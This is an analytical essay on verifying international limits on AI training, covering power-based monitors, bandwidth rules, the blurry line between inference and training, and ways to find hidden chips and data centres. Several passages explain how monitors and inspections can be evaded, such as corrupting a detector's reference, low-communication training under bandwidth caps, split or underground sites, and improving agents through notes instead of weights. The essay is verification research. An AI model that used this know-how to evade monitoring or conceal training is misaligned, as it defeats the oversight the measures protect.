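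The method's weakest point is the reference, the recordings of declared work used to fit the detector and set its threshold. If inspectors forget to record a declared activity, the mistake is usually obvious. A monitor whose reference had no recordings of idle chips was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time. Including recordings of AI training in the reference does more harm because it makes the monitor miss violations without raising extra alarms. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the threshold, the monitor stopped detecting the best-disguised run.

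Inspectors can test a monitor by running some training themselves. But the monitor with the corrupted threshold still caught more than 99% of undisguised training, so a test using undisguised training would have suggested that it was working. The test training has to be disguised in the ways that inspectors fear. Inspectors also need to watch the reference being recorded. The recording needs to be spread over several days, because a monitor using a reference recorded within about four minutes flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

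The experiment did not test disguises that adapt to the detector, or the disguise that had most reduced detection in earlier studies. The declared work came from one small model. A commercial site may serve dozens of models under changing loads, and the reference would have to include all of them.

### The alarms at 100,000 GPUs

One alarm in 8.8 hours is tolerable on a single chip, but at the same rate a site with 100,000 GPUs would raise about 11,000 alarms an hour. This estimate is rough because it is based on a single alarm. If alarms occur at random, the 95% confidence interval for the site is about 290 to 63,000 an hour. The chip was also idle for most of the test, so the rate at a busy site could be different.

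For the site to have only one false alarm a day, each GPU would have to average one every 2.4 million hours, about 270,000 times less often than observed. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take around 7.2 million GPU-hours without a false alarm, or 10,000 GPUs running for a month.

A verifier might not need such a low false alarm rate if it looked for several alarms at once, since a large training run uses many chips together. At the observed rate, a pod of 250 GPUs would have a false alarm about every two minutes. Ten in one pod within the same clock minute would happen by chance less than once a decade across the whole site if false alarms were independent, but they probably aren't. The chips in a pod share software, cooling and customers, so a routine update could trigger false alarms on all of them at once. This rule would also miss training on only a few chips.

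The verifier could instead use the alarms to choose which records to challenge. Rerunning one minute of a GPU's declared work for each of 11,000 alarms an hour would occupy about 180 GPUs, less than 0.2% of the site's total. If the rerun produced the same unusual current, the alarm was probably false. This would require exact records of what each chip was doing and a close match between the original chip and the one used for the rerun, and nobody has tested it.

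### What no one has tried in a working data centre

Laboratory tests have covered single parts of such a system, mostly on one chip at a time. Neither of the power experiments on real chips tested chips that share a power supply, as chips in a data centre do. Kimpson and colleagues plan to test their whole-site method on real groups of GPUs but don't yet have the equipment.

Nobody has run the complete tap-and-challenge system. Its estimated cost assumes that total traffic is no more than about a hundred times the volume of prompts and replies, but nobody outside the companies knows how much traffic the links carry. Engineers at Amodo are still testing whether glass splitters work on the fastest cables, which matters if a verifier wants to look inside a pod. Cankaya also leaves open how to power the taps safely and how a tap could raise an alarm that neither side can fake or block.

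*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reported no prototype of memory wipes, capacity accounting or reruns strict enough to slow training substantially. In a later note, its author was more hopeful, expecting some prototypes within months and considering memory checks and reruns the most likely to work. Cankaya wants a prototype of the whole design so that a paid red team can try to run undeclared work on monitored hardware and get the results out.

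## Is the line between inference and training clear enough to enforce?

Several of the measures for a monitored data centre, especially bandwidth limits, rely on training and inference using the machines differently. In ordinary large training runs, they do. But reinforcement learning often spends most of its time on inference, and newer training methods send far less data between machines, so a rule that distinguishes training from inference by network traffic is becoming less reliable.

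### How much data each one moves

In ordinary large-scale training, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model, and the groups average their gradients after every step to keep the copies identical. Groups that run inference for customers have nothing to average, because one reply doesn't depend on another.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. The model's gradients take up about 1.34 terabytes. If a training step lasts ten seconds, each group of chips has to send and receive that much per step, or about 270 gigabytes a second in total. During inference, a group of 72 chips that each write 10,000 tokens a second sends about 1.4 megabytes a second, nearly 200,000 times less.

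They also built a small prototype from two machines with two A100 chips each. Training moved 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while answering text questions moved about 10 kilobytes a second. A limit of 1 megabyte a second allowed text, images and short videos, although image generation came close at 700 kilobytes. Loading a model went over the limit and would need an exception. The monitor was software on the operator's own machines, so an operator could easily falsify its readings, and a data centre has far more than four chips. Still, the gap between training and inference traffic is so wide that it probably holds for ordinary training on larger systems too.

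### Training with less communication

The best-known way to reduce the traffic is DiLoCo. Each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The groups then average the total changes to their weights and continue from there. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin did this every 500 steps, the data moved during the run fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still detected the training because the exchanges stood out as bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second.

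According to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), earlier work had cut communication by a factor of up to 500 for models of up to 10 billion weights, but researchers mostly compared training loss and seldom tested how well the finished models performed. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pre-training a model with 107 billion weights over a connection of 1 gigabit a second, 357 times faster than the ordinary method over the same connection. The method in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) sends as little as 1% to 3% of the entries in each update. It reached a lower final loss than DiLoCo on models of up to 2 billion weights.

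In reinforcement learning, rounding makes even larger reductions possible. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of the weights, in the rounded form the model runs on, stay exactly the same after a training step. Developers usually run models with 16-bit numbers, and the common format can't register a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. A weight of 0.02 would have to change by about 0.00008, while a typical step changes it by about 0.000003. The training machines keep a more precise copy in which small changes add up, but machines that only run the model don't need an update to a weight until its rounded value changes. For a model with 7 billion weights, sending only the changed values shrinks an update from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes, and the receiving machine still ends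 up with identical weights. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports reductions of 60 to 101 times for models of 8 billion to 671 billion weights.

Strict bandwidth limits would still hinder these methods. At 1 megabyte a second, the 140-megabyte update takes over two minutes to send. Groups that train together exchange more, 1.77 gigabytes in the same study, which would take half an hour to send after only 50 seconds of computation. They could exchange updates less often, but doing so too rarely would make the model worse. Inspectors can't keep tightening the limit as training methods improve, though, because inference needs some bandwidth too.

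A legal definition based on bandwidth could also become outdated. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues counts chips as one cluster if they share a building, if the connections between machines exceed 25 gigabits a second in total, or if someone has networked them to work together. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that their method keeps chips busy 90% of the time at about 2.6 gigabits a second for the 7-billion-weight model. Chips in separate buildings could therefore train a model together while staying far below the 25-gigabit threshold. The clause about working together would still cover them, but an inspector can't check that clause by measuring bandwidth.

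### Training that is mostly inference

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the developer shifts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt is a rollout, and producing it is inference. A common method called GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and calculates for each attempt

A = (r − μ) / σ

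where r is its score, μ is the group's average score and σ is the standard deviation. A positive A makes an attempt like this one more likely in future, and a negative A makes it less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and a success scores 1, each success gets about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every A is zero, and the model learns nothing from computation that the developer has already paid for.

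In *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), rollouts took 84% of training time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model, both with 32 billion weights and answers of up to 16,000 tokens. The share exceeded 95% when the limit rose to 32,000 tokens or more. *SortedRL* (2026) gives 70% for answers of up to 16,000 tokens. The share was lower in two papers that used a model with only 1.5 billion weights, with an average of 65% across four algorithms in *SRT* (2026) and at least 50% in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026). *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) measured 49% with fairly short answers typical of a commercial service and 58% with longer reasoning.

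These are mainly shares of time, and the share of operations can be quite different. By the usual rule of thumb, writing a token takes 2 FLOP per weight and training on it takes 6. If a developer trains on a share f of the rollouts, the rollouts account for

2 / (2 + 6f)

of the FLOP, leaving aside the scoring. That is 25% if the developer uses every rollout and 77% if it uses one in ten. Rollouts take up more of the time than of the FLOP because a chip that writes one token after another spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. An inspector who watches the clock and one who counts FLOP could therefore disagree about whether the same run is mostly inference.

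Gholipour and colleagues note that developers generate rollouts with the same software that serves customers. A single rollout and a single reply to a customer may even be the same computation. That computation becomes part of training only when someone uses its result to change a model, perhaps later and on other machines. A limit on the ratio of training to inference would miss this use of inference. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* likewise predicts that checking the totals of training and inference would not be enough to stop covert development.

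Rollouts do leave some traces. Developers keep updating the weights on the machines that produce rollouts, so those machines soon run an unregistered model. An exact rerun would usually reveal the difference, but a rerun that allows for rounding would need many tokens to detect a small update. Repetition is another clue. He and colleagues report that a full training run goes through the same prompts 50 to 100 times, and that 75% to 95% of the tokens in an answer could be reused from the previous round. But automated testing also repeats prompts, so repetition alone would not prove a violation.

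### Three thresholds for monitored inference

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* raises the concern that monitored inference could support a small amount of unmonitored training. In the essay's example, a developer generates rollouts on the 95% of its chips that are monitored and calculates the updates on the other 5%, in undiscovered data centres. New weights would have to get into the monitored machines and rollouts would have to get out, but the author thought the prototypes of the time left enough slack for both. Training might then continue almost as efficiently as before.

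Part of this argument depends on a developer being able to discard most rollouts. The essay states that training on the most informative 5% works about as well as training on all of them, but it also cites an experiment in which results began to worsen when the developer kept one rollout in sixteen, or about 6%. A hidden site of that size might therefore slow the training more than the essay suggests.

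The author proposes three thresholds and expects that meeting any one of them would make training impractical with current methods.

| Measure | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity accounting | Declared work explains more than 95% of the computation or memory | The remainder would add little to what the hidden chips could do by themselves |
| Memory wipes | Every few minutes | A wipe would erase an updated model before all of it had arrived |
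| Reruns of outputs | Covert channels carry less than 0.01% of the output | Too few rollouts could leave for reinforcement learning to work well |

No prototype met any of these thresholds at the time. Wiping memory every few minutes looks the hardest, since Cankaya estimates that filling a pod's working memory takes tens of minutes.

Reruns had the clearest route to improvement. Prototypes at the time left covert channels of about 1% of the output, a hundred times the 0.01% threshold, but exact reruns would remove the part that comes from rounding. They would not stop leaks through radio, sound or power lines. Cankaya considers a leak of about one kilobit (125 bytes) a second realistic. A rack handles roughly 20 kilobytes of text a second, so its threshold is 2 bytes a second. A 125-byte leak each second from every rack would be about sixty times the threshold, but the same leak in total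 from a site with a thousand racks would be well within it.

In a later, more hopeful note, the author calls such measures feasible at short notice but does not relax the thresholds. Those thresholds are one person's estimates after about a week's work.

The author also guesses that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that get around such measures, unless AI sped up the research. That year might be enough for governments to install stronger safeguards in the chips themselves.

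Another approach is to distinguish inference from training by what each output depends on. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that inference can naturally be divided into small, separate computations but that frontier training can't. Anyone with the approved weights can reproduce a reply from its prompt, and even a million-token prompt takes up only about 2 megabytes. Reproducing a late training step also requires everything the model has learned so far. For a model with 100 billion weights, the current weights alone take up 200 gigabytes, 100,000 times as much as the prompt.

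Compressing each update does not remove this difference, because the changes accumulate. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning changed 5% to 30% of a model's weights over a whole run. For the 100-billion-weight model, even 5% of the weights would take up at least 10 gigabytes. The paper on compartmentalization argues that no frontier training run could pass its checks, even with a training method designed to pass them. But a small fine-tune that adds 10 million weights would take up about 20 megabytes, only ten times as much as the long prompt, so a rule based on size would separate it from inference much less clearly.

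### Progress without new weights

Suppose inspectors could detect every change to a model's weights. AI could still become more capable under such a ban, and the easiest way is to spend more computation on each answer. OpenAI's o1, as Gholipour and colleagues recount, improved steadily as it spent longer on a problem. A user can also run a model many times and keep the best result. If one attempt solves a problem with probability p, and the user can recognise a correct solution, the chance that k independent attempts include one is

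1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, 50 attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 92%, for 50 times the computation. Repeated attempts work well for software that has to pass a test and poorly for questions whose answers nobody can check. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes inference during deployment from inference that a developer uses within training, and expects the effects on governance to depend on which grows. A training limit could explicitly cover inference within training, but it would not cover the computation used to answer users.

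A model can also learn by writing things down. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives the example of someone who trips on a shoelace. A video of the fall would take a lot of storage, but the lesson fits in a short sentence about tying your shoes. The essay uses this to argue that training updates could become much smaller. The same lesson could also go into a text file that an AI agent reads before its next task, with no change to the model's weights.

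An agent that kept such notes for months could become much better at working with a particular company's software, and every reply would still have a valid proof. The notes would be part of the input, so inspectors who could read the records would at least find them. Notes are limited because the model has to read them each time and may lack the skill to apply them, but anyone can copy a useful file to thousands of other agents at once.

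Approved models can also help find better training methods. If they found one that needed half as much computation, a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that used to take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Much of this research needs only small experiments. Training a model with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a seventeenth of the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that a developer could train thousands of such small models, each within one rack, and pass only the results between racks.

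How far this could go depends on how well AI does research. By late 2026, AI was already doing some of the engineering. An AI wrote FlashProve's running programs from a formal specification, and Amodei wrote in September that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Neither shows how well AI can choose a research direction or invent a training method without people. But much of AI research is writing code and running experiments, so models that can do only this would still speed it up.

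### What a definition of training would need

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that "optimizes an AI's parameters" through gradients or other methods of search or learning. This wording covers methods that try random changes to the weights and keep the best. Their draft agreement bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. For models trained before the agreement, it bans further training above 10²³ FLOP.

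The definition includes reinforcement learning but does not specify whether rollouts count towards the total. If a developer trains on one rollout in ten, the rollouts and updates together take about 4.3 times as much computation as the updates alone. A limit of 10²³ FLOP that counted only updates would then allow about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP in total. The total should include all rollouts, even discarded ones, and the computation used to score them. It should also include successive rounds of training on the same model, or a developer could split one long run into several permitted ones.

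Extra weights that a developer stores in a separate file and adds to an approved model also need to count as a change to that model. Otherwise the main weights would still match the register while the model behaved differently.

The rule for monitored machines can be simpler. They may run only registered weights, including any additions, and may not change them. An inspector can test this without deciding whether a reply was for a customer or for a training run. The rule would not stop someone from training another model on the replies elsewhere, so the definition of training should also count the computation that produced the replies once someone trains on them.

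Prompting and other methods that change no weights fall outside this definition of a training run. Scher and colleagues also explicitly exclude them from a separate definition of the methods used to create frontier models. This is sensible, because a definition of training that included every way of making a model more useful would count an ordinary user's notes as a training run. These methods need their own rules, such as a requirement to repeat safety tests with the tools, notes and computation that people actually use. Scher and colleagues propose a separate ban on research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification. Proofs of inference would not enforce that ban, since an approved model could do the forbidden research with its weights unchanged.

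## Could undeclared training elsewhere be found?

A verifier can't use taps, meters or reruns to detect training on hidden chips without knowing which building the chips are in. How hard the chips are to find depends on how many a cheater would need.

### What a small hidden share could train

Suppose a country has 4 million H100-equivalents and hides 5% of them. At the sustained speed used earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, the 200,000 hidden chips would together perform 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. They would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks and 6 × 10²⁶ in 90 days.

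The draft agreement discussed earlier would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and these chips would pass that limit within four hours. A comparison with frontier runs is rougher because it relies on extrapolation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early catalogue of ten ways to detect cheating, says the most powerful systems of the time were trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP. If training computation has kept doubling every six months since then, frontier runs now use roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

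| Size of the run | Time with 5% hidden (200,000 chips) | Time with 0.5% hidden (20,000 chips) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft agreement's ban) | 3.5 hours | 35 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (the frontier in 2024) | 35 hours | 14 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 14 days | 145 days |
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP (a guess at the frontier in late 2026) | 43 days | 434 days |

If only 0.5% of the country's chips were hidden, a frontier run on them would take more than a year, but they could still easily exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. About 320 chips, or 0.008% of the country's stock, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. A verifier may therefore be able to find preparations for a frontier-sized run but have little hope of enforcing a much lower limit everywhere.

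The times are calculated on the assumption that the hidden chips work as efficiently as those in an ordinary data centre. A secret site short of engineers and spare parts would probably be slower.

### Counting chips from factory to site

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than buildings, partly because AI chips come from fewer than 20 factories. A state that has the chips can probably hide them in clusters of 5,000, since they look much like other computers. Searching for buildings would also waste a lot of effort, because more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI when the report appeared in 2024. Some of the largest sites ran secret government networks that no state would open to inspectors.

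Chip accounting works like stocktaking. The verifier establishes an opening count, follows every addition and removal, and compares the result with what the state has declared:

unexplained chips = opening stock + made + imported − exported − destroyed − declared

Inspectors can detect missing chips without visiting every one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes checking the location and owner of randomly sampled chips, from manufacture until destruction, using cameras and hard-to-copy identifiers. Suppose a register lists all 4 million chips and the state has secretly moved 5% of them. A random sample of 100 would have a 99% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 0.5% were missing, a sample of 600 would have a 95% chance.

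Sampling can't reveal chips that were never in the register. A state could have bought them before the agreement, smuggled them in or made them in an unmonitored factory. Wasil and colleagues name older chips and local manufacture as the obvious ways to evade customs checks.

A verifier could also check local chip manufacture by counting a component the chips need. The research group Epoch AI finds that the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, currently limits how many AI chips the Chinese company Huawei can finish. A verifier who knew how much of this memory Huawei had could estimate the maximum number of chips it could make, even if the factory's records were false. Stockpiles and smuggled memory would make that estimate less certain.

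The chips could also report where they are. A server at a known location sends the chip a random message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip can seem further away by delaying its reply, but it can't seem nearer. As with attestation, the weak point is the signing key. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 restatement of the institute's own *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warns that designers of current chips did not plan for an attacker with a state's resources.

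A more forceful design makes a chip slow down unless the verifier regularly renews its licence, so hidden chips soon become useless. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that this would let the verifier disable another state's computers, which few governments would accept without a veto of their own. The design also does not affect the millions of chips already in use, unless someone puts them in sealed servers that enforce the licence.

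### Evidence from smuggling

American export controls on AI chips have been a test of chip tracking since 2022. In some ways, tracking chips is harder under these controls than it would be under a treaty, because China never agreed to them and no register of chips exists.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The central estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total computing capacity and more than three times the hidden stock in the example.

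That range comes from two separate calculations. One starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The share of smuggling that investigators detected is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI assumes it is probably between 10% and 80%, with a middle value of 25% that draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. If every allegation were true, a share of 80% would imply 375,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, and 10% would imply 3 million.

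The other calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell. The two calculations give central estimates of about 530,000 and 700,000 chips. Their closeness is somewhat reassuring, but both rely on press reports and share some cases.

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged the co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that they allegedly faked documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits. An inspector who only counted servers would have missed this, so inspectors need to verify the identity of each chip they sample, preferably by having it run a calculation that a dummy could not.

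A simple stock count found a shortfall at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 or so may have gone to China, though Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

Customs records can disagree in a similar way. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap, but countries also classify goods and record their origins differently. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched trade data for shipments that explicitly mentioned restricted Nvidia chips. It found 50 such shipments, worth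 $13.4 million, that had reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. That is less than half a percent of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian figures, though C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

Customs officers sometimes intercept smuggled chips. The OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026) describes the seizure of 72 servers that the sender had declared as computer components. If each held eight chips, a state would need about 350 such shipments to collect 200,000. It could tolerate losing some of the chips, but each seizure would give investigators names and bank accounts to follow. Epoch AI similarly notes that when repeat offenders are caught, their earlier deals often come to light.

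### How well outsiders know a country's stock

To find hidden chips by subtraction, a verifier needs to know the total. Public estimates are far too rough for this. The newsletter ChinaTalk tried to add up every chip available to Chinese organisations in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*:

| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
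| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The range for the total is 3 million chips wide, fifteen times the 200,000 hidden chips in the example. Only the figure for legal purchases is precise enough for a gap of 200,000 to be noticeable.

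A second calculation, which worked backwards from what China's AI models would need, also gave about 2.8 million. But ChinaTalk says it is confident only to within an order of magnitude. News of the Super Micro case alone raised its estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own data on Chinese computing capacity as a lower bound.

Even chips that nobody is hiding can be hard to count. In April 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, which was 5% of the estimate and five times the hidden stock. It had not properly subtracted chips belonging to the American company Oracle.

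Outsiders have to work from published sources, such as the earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage listed in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. An agreement could give inspectors the manufacturers' order books and serial numbers, which should greatly narrow the range for new chips. Suppliers of cooling and power equipment have useful records too. Wasil and colleagues add that banks could report unusually large purchases, though a buyer could spread its orders over many shell companies. None of these records would settle how many older chips still work or where they went after a resale.

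More than a third of ChinaTalk's total is outside China. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, used Nvidia chips in data centres there and planned to take the finished models home. Malaysia was still checking the report at the time. A count of chips on a state's own territory would miss such a project, so cloud companies everywhere would have to identify their customers and report large jobs.

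### What satellites and electricity use reveal

A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, so a hidden stock of 200,000 at one site would need about 240 megawatts, close to the 300 megawatts published for Colossus, the American company xAI's supercomputer site in Memphis. Less efficient chips would need more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia uses 170 megawatts for the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. At that rate, the hidden stock would need about 420 megawatts.

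Sites this large are hard to disguise in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what analysts look for: a huge flat-roofed hall, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and banks of cooling fans. From the number and type of cooling units, they estimate how much heat the site can remove, then how much power it uses and how many chips that power could run. For Colossus, this gave an estimate of 200 to 500 megawatts.

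Images can also expose a false declaration. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. In the United Arab Emirates, a builder announced in April 2025 that a data centre's steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations.

Satellite images can also indicate whether a building is in use. Epoch AI judged one building at Horinger to be operating partly because some of its cooling fans had coloured fringes in an August 2026 image. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan can appear with such fringes. But images don't show who is using the chips or for what. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another site in Inner Mongolia has 123,000 H100-equivalents, but says only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the company behind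 TikTok.

Satellites are much worse at finding a site that nobody has mentioned. The Federation of American Scientists considers images poorly suited to it, and Epoch AI studies images only after finding sites through news, databases, social media and company announcements, which a secret site would not have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the 13 large American sites the group first tracked held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide. The project set out to cover only the largest sites, but that still left roughly 12.5 million H100-equivalents somewhere else.

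A data centre's heat is harder to hide than its shape, because nearly all the electricity its chips use becomes heat. Wasil and colleagues therefore consider infrared images particularly promising. They also describe how a state could hide the heat by putting the data centre underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water. The state could also build next to a steelworks or power station, where heat would be expected.

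Monitoring electricity has similar limits. A verifier might obtain grid data through spying, or install meters if the state agreed, and look for large loads that no declared factory or town accounts for. An unexplained 240 megawatts would stand out on most grids. But Wasil and colleagues point out that a data centre inside a power station could run without drawing power from the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that the US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors, each able to supply tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. The 20,000 chips in the smaller case would need only about 24 megawatts, which one such reactor could supply.

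### Inspecting a suspect site

Inspectors can use signs such as a hot roof or a suspicious purchase to decide where to look. Wasil and colleagues suggest challenge inspections, which a party can demand at short notice when it suspects a violation, as the rules on chemical weapons already allow. Inspectors would check the site for AI chips and compare the identifiers of any they found with the register.

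Inspectors would need to arrive quickly. A cluster of 5,000 chips fits in 625 eight-chip servers, which a small convoy of lorries could take away overnight. The cooling pipes and heavy power cables left behind would be suspicious but wouldn't prove what the site was for. A building with 200,000 chips could not be emptied so fast.

A hidden cluster might also be inside a data centre that inspectors already visit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that inspectors study the building plans and visit during construction to check for concealed rooms. But it treats inspections and satellite images as supplements, because a careful state could avoid drawing suspicion to a site. It also notes that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. That would help with military bases, where a state can most easily hide a cluster and justify keeping inspectors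 out.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It describes inspectors who work alongside employees at AI companies and data centres, question them, and use AI to search company files. It argues that hiding an unapproved training run from these inspectors would be very hard. This seems right for a company's known sites, but a state would presumably use a site the inspectors didn't know about. Inspectors at the company might still notice that some of its best engineers had stopped coming to work.

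### People who know

Every hidden site needs people, any of whom might reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counted the contributors that developers listed for well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many others who could notice a violation, such as builders, electricians and suppliers' staff.

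If each person who knows about a secret project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, a project that 287 people know about has a 94% chance of exposure in that time, while one that 20 people know about has an 18% chance. Nobody knows how likely any one person is to report, so these figures are most useful for comparing projects of different sizes. To reduce the risk of exposure, a state would keep the group small, choose loyal people and watch them closely. It could also threaten their families, which would make all of them less likely to talk.

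An agreement could make whistleblowing easier. Wasil and colleagues propose rewards, legal protection and secure channels. They also suggest regular in-person interviews, because a state might block other contact with the verifier. American financial regulators already pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that their information leads to. In one case against the bank Merrill Lynch, three people together received $83 million. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also proposes confidentially showing employees some of what their employer has declared. An engineer who knows that a site has 6,000 chips could then notice that the company had declared only 5,000.

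Interviews may also expose people who try to keep the secret but tell inconsistent stories. Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers without the suspected state's consent. Their findings are harder to use in public, because an agency may lose a source if it explains how it knows something. Smaller countries would have to trust what the larger ones told them.

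These methods need little new technology, and they work wherever the chips are. But they may weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering. A training project that once needed hundreds of specialists might need a few dozen people, some of whom only maintain the building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the possibility of requiring AI models that do engineering to refuse such work and report it. A state could remove that behaviour from its models, but it would need people to do so, and they would also know about the violation.

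### Forty small sites instead of one

The low-communication training methods described earlier allow the hidden chips to be spread across several buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a run on 100,000 chips in 20 data centres and suggests that a state would readily pay 30% more to avoid detection. If splitting the 200,000 chips in the example among 40 sites required 30% more computation, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would take 19 days instead of 14.

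Each site would then use about 6 megawatts, as much power as 5,500 American homes. By a 2023 estimate, the world had around 500 data centres above 10 megawatts, and smaller ones are more common. Satellites and grid data would be nearly useless for finding sites this small, especially if the chips went into halls that already housed ordinary servers.

However, the state would have to hide 40 sites. If each had an independent 5% chance of discovery, the verifier would have an 87% chance of finding at least one. If a single large site would have had a 50% chance of discovery, splitting the chips would make the state safer only if the chance for each small site fell below 1.7%. The state may well achieve that against satellites, but it would be harder against whistleblowers, because every site needs its own technicians and deliveries, and all 40 have to exchange data. The chances also would not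 be fully independent, since one informant in the central team might know about every site.

MIRI's *Summary* warns that watching only large data centres would push cheats towards many small ones. Chip accounting avoids this problem because a register would show 200,000 chips missing whether they went to one site or many. But if developers could train large models on gaming computers, a register of data-centre chips would not cover those machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice anyone collecting many of these computers.

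### A fixed limit weakens each year

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the requirement falls about threefold a year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would become much easier to train in secret:

| Years from now | FLOP for the same ability | Chips to finish in 90 days | Power |
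|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 39 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 | 13 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 4.3 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 1.4 MW |

The table assumes that the state keeps using H100s. Computation per watt in new chips grows about 1.6 times each year, so the power needed would fall faster if the state could smuggle in newer chips. The threefold rate comes from a period of open research and heavy investment. A halt might slow it, while AI that automates research could speed it up.

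A fixed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore permit more capable models every year. The parties could lower it by a factor of three each year to keep the permitted capability constant, but after three years they would have to detect runs that needed only 1,200 chips.

The stock of chips is growing as well. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the stock of the country in the example grew at that rate, it would reach 10 million H100-equivalents a year later, and the same 5% would be 500,000.

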